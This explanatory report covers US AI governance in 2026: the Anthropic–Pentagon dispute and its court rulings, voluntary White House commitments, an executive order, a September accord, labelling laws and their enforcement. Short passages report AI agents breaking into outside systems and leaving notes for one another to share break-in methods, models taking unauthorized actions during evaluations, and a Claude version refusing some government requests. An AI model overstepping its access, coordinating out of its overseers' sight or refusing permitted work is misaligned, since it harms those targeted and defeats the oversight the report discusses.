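A company's own guidelines can conflict with the government's. Anthropic's rules for military customers using its Claude models were looser than those for the public and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

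The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted these limits at first and gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But that autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. The memo's section on "responsible AI" was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

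Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would not hold a veto over the department. On February 24 he gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

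The government was worried about Anthropic's control over Claude. An official memo cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The department said this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch". In 2025, though, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows that a supplier's safeguards can interrupt government work even without bad intent. The two sides later resolved that problem.

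Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

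| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
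| Notice | The company should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterward was enough |
| Result | Label and wider ban unlawful | Label stands |

Lin relied partly on the government's conduct. Just before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the department finalized the label, a senior official told the company that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

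The appeals judges accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law but said it did not govern the broader one. The broader law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as deliberate deception because the same law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think that openly enforcing a contract's terms qualified.

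People outside the case also disagree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, published his statement. CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

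The department has a strong case for refusing to buy a product whose limits it dislikes. Treating an openly stated limit as a security threat is harder to justify, because a supplier that hides its reservations would then be less likely to be labelled a threat than one that discloses them. But under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the department did not have to show that the company was hostile.

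On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse thought the D.C. Circuit likely would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

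### Are the principles too vague?

Critics say that words such as "fair" and "responsible" are too vague to guide anyone. The triage model's results support this view. It flags 93 percent of urgent patients who are fluent in English and 78 percent of those who are not, and neither the Defense Department's principle of "equitable" AI nor NIST's quality of fairness settles whether that gap is acceptable. A manager who wants to buy the model can call it fair because it treats identical notes identically, while a colleague who opposes the purchase can call it unfair because it misses urgent patients who are not fluent in English at more than three times the rate of those who are.

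Defenders of flexible standards reply that a fixed number would often be wrong. Software that misses 10 percent of urgent patients may be tolerable when a nurse also examines everyone, but not when it works alone. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. NIST published its framework less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was able to add advice on generative AI the following year without rewriting the framework's four functions.

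The reply works better for procedures than for values. An organization can test a model on its own patients whatever the technology, and an outsider can check whether it did, but the outsider cannot check whether it followed an instruction to be fair. The most practical remedy is to let each organization choose its own limits but require it to publish them before testing. The hospital could still set a limit of 30 percent, but it would have to defend that figure to its patients.

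Another drawback of flexible wording is that officials can change its meaning without changing the words. The Defense Department's earlier policy used the phrase "responsible AI," and Hegseth's memo used the same phrase to introduce a demand for fewer limits.

However, more precise principles would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic. The two sides might have argued about whether "mass surveillance" covered, say, analyzing location data bought from phone apps. But they understood each other well enough to see that they disagreed about whether the company that made the model or the government that used it should decide. The federal guidelines don't specify who should.

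## What have AI companies promised the White House?

Since 2023, AI companies have promised the White House that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, mark AI-generated content and let outsiders audit their safety controls. They made these promises through three voluntary schemes, none of which includes a penalty for breaking them. But the government has other ways to put pressure on companies, and in June 2026 it used one of them to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

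| | 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14409 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 16 companies | Developers that choose to | Six companies |
| Main promises | Eight, from safety testing to watermarks | Government access to certain models for up to 30 days | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Who checks | No official body | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, in secret | Company staff, outside auditors and board committees |
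| What companies must publish | Reports on their models' abilities, limits and risks | Nothing | Apparently nothing |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies signed the first set of commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised President Biden's White House that they would:

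1. search their models for dangers by attacking them as an enemy might, which is known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and leaks
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-made sound and images, along with tools for checking them
6. publish their models' abilities, limits and suitable uses
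7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology

The fifth promise left out text, as California's AI Transparency Act still does.

The commitments applied only to future models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so a small company whose models never surpassed OpenAI's would have had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

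The companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place. In June 2026 OpenAI still listed them among the building blocks of a federal safety framework.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The White House never set up a way to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public documents. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the promises' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three tests: whether the company stored the weights securely, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited which employees could access the weights.

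Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every test, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and settled the rest with their two co-authors.

The companies passed 53 percent of the tests on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of 30. Apple did worst, with 4, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

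| Promise | Average score, percent |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance data | 92 |
| Public reporting | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 |
| Sharing information | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 35 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34 |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir zero for protecting weights in one place and full marks in another. On either figure, this was the weakest area, and it matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies have some reason not to describe their security in detail, since that could help a thief. But at least one company passed each of the three tests, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

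The high score for watermarks is misleading because half of the companies made no image or audio models and passed those tests automatically. Cohere, for example, passed 13 of the 30 tests, but four of those were about marking content it did not produce. Excluding those four tests would lower its score from 43 to 35 percent. The eight companies that made image or audio models still averaged 84 percent, and most of them followed the C2PA standard, but Apple scored zero.

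A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept a promise. The company may still have kept it, because only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. For example, a company could have an excellent program for catching disloyal employees without disclosing it.

Passing does not prove good conduct either. Meta passed the child protection test because it worked with two child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' abilities, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

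Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, suited to each company's business. They also suggest that companies report publicly after six months on what they have done about each promise. This would take little effort and would help outsiders distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted without disclosing it.

### Government access before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, moved the White House away from the hands-off approach of his first year back in office, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had postponed signing a similar order on May 21 because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. The final order gave the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in the May draft, according to Tom's Hardware.

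The order is mainly about hacking. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but it can also help the hospital fix them first. The order is meant to give defenders a head start, and its text, as the White House published it, sets out how:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
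2. A developer that chooses to take part asks whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has selected together with the government. The partners use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

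Suppose a developer plans to give its trusted partners a new model on October 1. The government could have access from September 1. A water company among those partners could start using the model in October to find and repair flaws in its software, before the developer released the model to everyone else.

Developers can decline to take part without penalty under the order. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so as worded, the order would not cover a model just because it made biological weapons easier to design.

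### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework.

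What outsiders know about the framework comes from people who have seen it or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected these accounts:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
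- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it.

The limit on employees could matter a good deal, because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and most proposals for regulating AI would apply only once a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, while running partly on a model OpenAI had not released.

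The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The government can still test these models after release, as the federal testing center has done. But nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a test before release would be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

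The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because it stops developers from training on the questions, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee the most capable models and is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system.

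### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's basic design. The director of the NSA currently both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision.

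These centers have the secure buildings and technical staff the work requires. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a center might hesitate to point out a mistake by its main customer. An extra assessment would also take time, and a week would use almost a quarter of the 30 days.

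The second, simpler change would be for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A water company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a chosen partner's rival could see why it was left out. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified test, so there seems to be no security reason against it.

### The September 2026 accord

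On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a document with one page of text and a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed those commitments but did not sign the 2026 document.

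The document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what each layer might do. OpenAI's researchers later traced the break-in to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents used these notes to share ways of breaking into systems and to divide up the work.

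1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A monitor that read the agents' notes might have raised an alarm in May.
2. **An internal checking team.** Other employees confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find. They could plant a suspicious note and see whether the monitor noticed it.
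3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The last layer, a committee that hears directly from the checking team, may be the most useful. Better monitoring does not help if managers ignore the results, and the committee gives the directors a chance to overrule them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

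The third layer depends heavily on who does the auditing. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Public companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and the auditors follow common standards. AI evaluators have no such standards yet, though the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop some.

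Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. In a case that Nolan describes, the evaluation company Irregular set up a test incorrectly and gave a Meta model access to the internet, and the model broke into another company's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two American models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its evaluations in July. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

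### Is a "morally binding" promise enough?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but he announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it more as an achievement, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

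Trump's main argument for self-policing was that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. This is partly true, since a company's engineers know its systems best. But the federal testing center and its British counterpart already examine leading models, and the accord relies on outside auditors.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a mostly positive step toward an industry standard, but one that leaves questions open. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is stronger for now, because two companies could both truthfully claim to have all four layers even if one had 200 people checking its models and the other had five.

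The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one way. An outsider can find out fairly easily whether a company has an independent board committee or has hired an auditor, whereas "protect children" can mean almost anything. But the accord has the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments: the companies do not have to show the public what they have done. A company that falsely claims in public to have an auditor may face a charge of deceiving consumers, but the accord adds nothing to that existing law.

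### The Super Intelligence Force

After the signing, Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would sit on it. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Force's exact duties and its relation to the board remain unclear.

Without authority from a statute, the Force could not fine a company for ignoring the accord or make one hand over an audit. It could still be influential if it brought problems to agencies that do have such powers.

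### How voluntary are the schemes?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both cases.

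Export controls are binding rules on sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, and a company that breaks them can face heavy penalties. They can have a wide reach in AI because a model offered online usually has users in many countries.

Lawfare's title reflects the view that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already complained in August of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A developer that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. Trump's February order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products gives developers a similar reason.

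The order's section on AI models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that limit applies only to what officials can do under that section, and the Commerce Department keeps the powers it has under other laws. The framework can therefore be voluntary while the government can still force a model off the market.

There are also reasons to doubt that this amounts to licensing. Developers can legally skip the review described in the order, whereas a licensing system would make every company wait for permission. Open-weight models do not seem to need a review. The action against Anthropic came almost two months before the framework was ready, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to take part.

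The order therefore does not amount to licensing, but the few companies that make the most capable models are under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. In some ways, their position is less secure than under a formal license, because a licensing law would normally set out the criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. A company that was not at the August briefing cannot read the framework's rules.

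If a developer declined the review and released a covered model anyway, the government's response would settle much of the argument. The framework would look voluntary in practice as well as on paper if the government did nothing, but Thierer's description would be hard to dispute if the Commerce Department responded with export controls.

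## How are labelling laws and voluntary promises enforced?

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do most of the enforcement and can choose which cases to bring. No prosecutor is known to have sued anyone under California's AI Transparency Act by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, accusing the company of misleading the public about its safeguards.

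### Who can act, and what do they have to prove?

| Who can act | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, and in California some city and county lawyers | A breach of a state labeling, consumer protection or nuisance law | Penalties, and often a court order to change |
| FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | An order, with penalties if the company breaks it |
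| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | An unlawful call or a false caller ID | Fines |
| Agencies that buy AI or fund research | A breach of the contract or grant terms | Ending the deal, and sometimes recovering money |
| Injured people | A breach of a law that lets them sue, and usually harm to themselves | Damages, and sometimes a court order |

Contract terms can be stricter than any statute, but normally only the parties can enforce them. Suppose a supplier certifies that its chatbot passed political neutrality tests, but never ran them. The federal agency that bought the chatbot can end the contract, but a member of the public who gets a biased answer from it cannot enforce the contract. If the supplier knew the certificate was false and the falsehood mattered to the agency's decision to pay, the Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's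 loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can file that suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

Grants work in a similar way. If a university spends its AI safety grant on something else, the agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover the costs or end the award. These measures protect the money but don't get the research done.

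Private suits depend on the wording of each statute. California's SB 243 lets people injured by a companion chatbot operator's violation sue for $1,000 per violation (Terms.Law, 2026) or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A group of 500 users could claim at least $500,000, which makes the case worth a lawyer's time even if each person lost little. But each user must have suffered an actual injury, which is hard to show if the operator only left out a notice.

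The AI Transparency Act does not give private individuals a right to sue, according to Morgan Lewis. Even with that right, few people would know when to sue, because they cannot see whether a picture has a hidden mark.

### Penalties under the labeling laws

The sums below are for one violation, except where the table gives a daily rate.

| Law | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | $5,000, with each day counting separately |
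| New York, companion chatbots | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, invented performers in advertisements | $1,000 the first time, then $5,000 |
| Utah, chatbots | Up to $2,500 |
| Maine, chatbots | Up to $10,000 if intentional |
| California's SB 243, companion chatbots | $1,000 or actual losses, whichever is higher |
| Florida, political advertisements | Up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine |
| Federal robocall law, suits by recipients | $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if willful |
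| Take It Down Act, websites and apps | Up to $53,088 |

New York's $1,000 penalty for an undisclosed performer is small compared with the cost of a national advertising campaign, so a company that cared only about money might pay it and leave the commercial unchanged. The daily penalty for companion chatbots gives an operator a much stronger reason to fix the problem quickly.

### Thirty days of unmarked pictures

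Under SB 1000, as published by CalMatters, the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the $5,000 penalty. If they win, the violator must also pay their reasonable legal costs, which makes a case more affordable for a small city.

Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 pictures a day and a fault leaves all of them unmarked for 30 days. The Act does not say whether the violation is the faulty system or each unmarked picture. If the faulty system counts as a single violation, the penalty is $5,000 a day for 30 days, or $150,000.

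| What counts as a violation | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The system, each day | 30 × $5,000 | $150,000 |
| The system and a missing verification tool, each day | 60 × $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Each picture | 30,000 × $5,000 | $150 million |

The daily rule favors the first reading, because there would be little need to count days if every picture counted anyway. But the Act requires a mark in "any image", so a prosecutor could argue that each unmarked image is a violation. California courts have sometimes counted individual items under other consumer laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the count included individual brochures.

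For an honest technical fault, a judge would probably count one violation per system per day. The Act sets the penalty at $5,000 per violation, not "up to" $5,000, so a judge who counted each picture as a violation could do little to reduce the total unless it breached the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

SB 1000 kept the $5,000 penalty, the daily count and the list of enforcers, but it changed several other parts of enforcement:

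- **Older suits.** A suit filed before September 30, 2026, cannot continue if the conduct is now legal. A prosecutor could not have pressed on with a case about a missing visible label, for example. The clause mentions only suits already filed, so it leaves some doubt about new suits over old conduct.
- **Licensees.** Under the earlier text, which the law firm Orrick reproduced on its InfoBytes site, prosecutors could seek a court order and legal fees against a business that kept using an AI system after losing its license. SB 1000 deleted that provision. Such a business now seems to face the ordinary $5,000 penalty, but the daily rule names only AI companies, large platforms and camera makers. An advertising agency that ignored a notice for 30 days might therefore owe $5,000 rather than $150,000, unless it also counted as an AI company.
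- **Reports.** The attorney general must set up a way for AI companies to report licensees that do not restore the mark or stop using the system.
- **False claims about assistive technology.** The special $50,000 penalty also applies to each day, so 30 days would cost $1.5 million. It expires on January 1, 2029, along with the exemption it protects.

The Act no longer mentions court orders to stop a violation. A prosecutor could probably still get such an order under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes.

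### Missing detection tools

Some companies appear to have broken the Act in its first weeks. For their August 2026 review, Indicator and WITNESS chose companies with enough monthly traffic to meet the original Act's threshold, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Most of the seven companies without a public detector therefore could not easily claim to be too small to be covered. Gonzalez, who covered the review for Compliance Week, also wrote that the missing tools seemed to violate California law.

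A company that offered no tool during the 59 days of the original rules could owe 59 × $5,000, or $295,000, and all seven together could owe about $2.1 million. These are upper estimates for that one duty. Some companies may have added a tool after the review or had one that the testers missed, though a tool that professional investigators cannot find is not very accessible to the public.

SB 1000 kept the duty to provide a tool, so these companies can still be sued. It made compliance easier by letting a company send users to another company's tool. Prosecutors may have brought no cases because legislators were still rewriting the law when it took effect, and they preferred to wait for the final version. If prosecutors still bring no cases after the platforms' duties begin in January 2027, companies will have less reason to take the penalties seriously.

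### When a voluntary promise becomes binding

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Six companies promised outside checks in the September 2026 White House accord. If one of them tells business customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls when no auditor has looked at them, the FTC could treat that statement as deception. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might well rely on such a statement.

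The FTC would find it harder to challenge a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because such a promise is difficult to prove false. A broken promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a false statement about the present, because the company may have meant to keep the promise when it made it. Section 5 is therefore easiest to enforce against specific claims, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer of them.

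The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It gets an order, usually by agreement, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook, for example, settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating the 2012 order.

### Workado and the 98 percent claim

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company claimed more than 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to a Federal Register notice (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. On 1,000 such texts, a detector with 53 percent accuracy would make about 470 mistakes, compared with about 20 at 98 percent accuracy and about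 500 from tossing a coin.

The FTC said Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing, while telling customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool might therefore have worked better for a professor checking a research paper than for an editor checking a travel blog, but Workado had sold it for both purposes.

The FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025 and approved the final order on August 28, as Frankfurt Kurnit reported in *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It also has to keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), and the settlement included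 no fine.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that exaggerates how well its watermark survives editing or falsely claims to mark all its images. The FTC would need test results, though, and outsiders often cannot test a company's private watermark. The agency's power to demand documents would help.

The FTC has taken a narrower view of deception involving AI since 2025. In September 2024, under Chair Lina Khan, it announced several AI cases, including one against Rytr, a writing service whose customers could generate detailed product reviews with little input. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, citing the AI Action Plan and finding that the original complaint had not established a violation.

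The FTC still pursues companies for false claims about their own products, which is why the Workado case went ahead under Ferguson. But it is now less willing to blame a toolmaker for what its customers might do. A company whose image generator leaves out watermarks, and which makes no claims about them, probably faces little risk under Section 5 at present.

### The fine for the fake Biden calls

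The political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million and check its customers' identities more carefully.

The FCC fined Kramer for making the calls appear to come from a local political figure's telephone number, which is illegal if the caller intends to defraud or harm someone. It penalized Lingo for vouching for that number without properly checking it. Neither penalty was for failing to disclose that the voice was AI, so both would have been possible if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

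New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it. Collecting a fine is also harder than imposing one, because the Justice Department has to sue anyone who does not pay an FCC fine.

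### First cases under the Take It Down Act

In April 2026, James Strahler II of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had sent women harassing messages with real and AI-made nude images of them, and he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026).

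A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that September, as 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. Most of the sentence must reflect the other crimes, since the Act allows at most two years for publishing a fake intimate image of an adult.

The FTC enforces the Act's removal rules and has taken complaints about websites and apps since those rules began in May. People can also report a platform that offers no way to request removal, according to the FTC (2026). The agency later sent letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, warning that they appeared to have no such process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC also said in the letter that it was not making a formal finding that the recipient had broken the law.

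The FTC is not known to have sued any platform under the Act so far. Some of the 12 might argue that they only make images and do not publish them, in which case the removal duty might not apply. The Justice Department can also act against publishers directly. In June 2026 it seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

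### Safe harbors for companies that follow NIST

A legislature can give a voluntary guideline some legal force by rewarding companies that follow it. Texas did this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce it, and he must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation.

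A company also has a defense if it meets two conditions:

1. It substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognized framework for managing AI risk.
2. It discovers the violation through its own internal review.

Suppose an employee at a Texas bank deliberately sets up its loan chatbot to discourage applicants of one race. The bank has a defense if it follows the NIST profile and its own reviewers catch the employee, but this defense does not apply if a newspaper exposes the scheme first. The law also offers a defense to companies that find a violation through testing or feedback, even if they don't follow the NIST profile.

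Supporters of safe harbors argue that they encourage companies to look for problems, since companies that find them early are safer than those that avoid looking. Critics reply that a company can formally follow NIST guidance while setting very weak limits. The Texas rule partly addresses this criticism by requiring a company to have actually found the violation.

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST extends its planned revision of the framework to the profile, the standard for a legal defense in Texas could change without a vote by the state legislature. Colorado's 2024 AI law also included a defense based on the NIST framework. The state has since repealed that law's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

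### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 makes some companies' safety promises binding. Governor Newsom approved the law on September 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and most of it took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models.

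The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow that framework
- publish a report on each new advanced model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days
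- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages it

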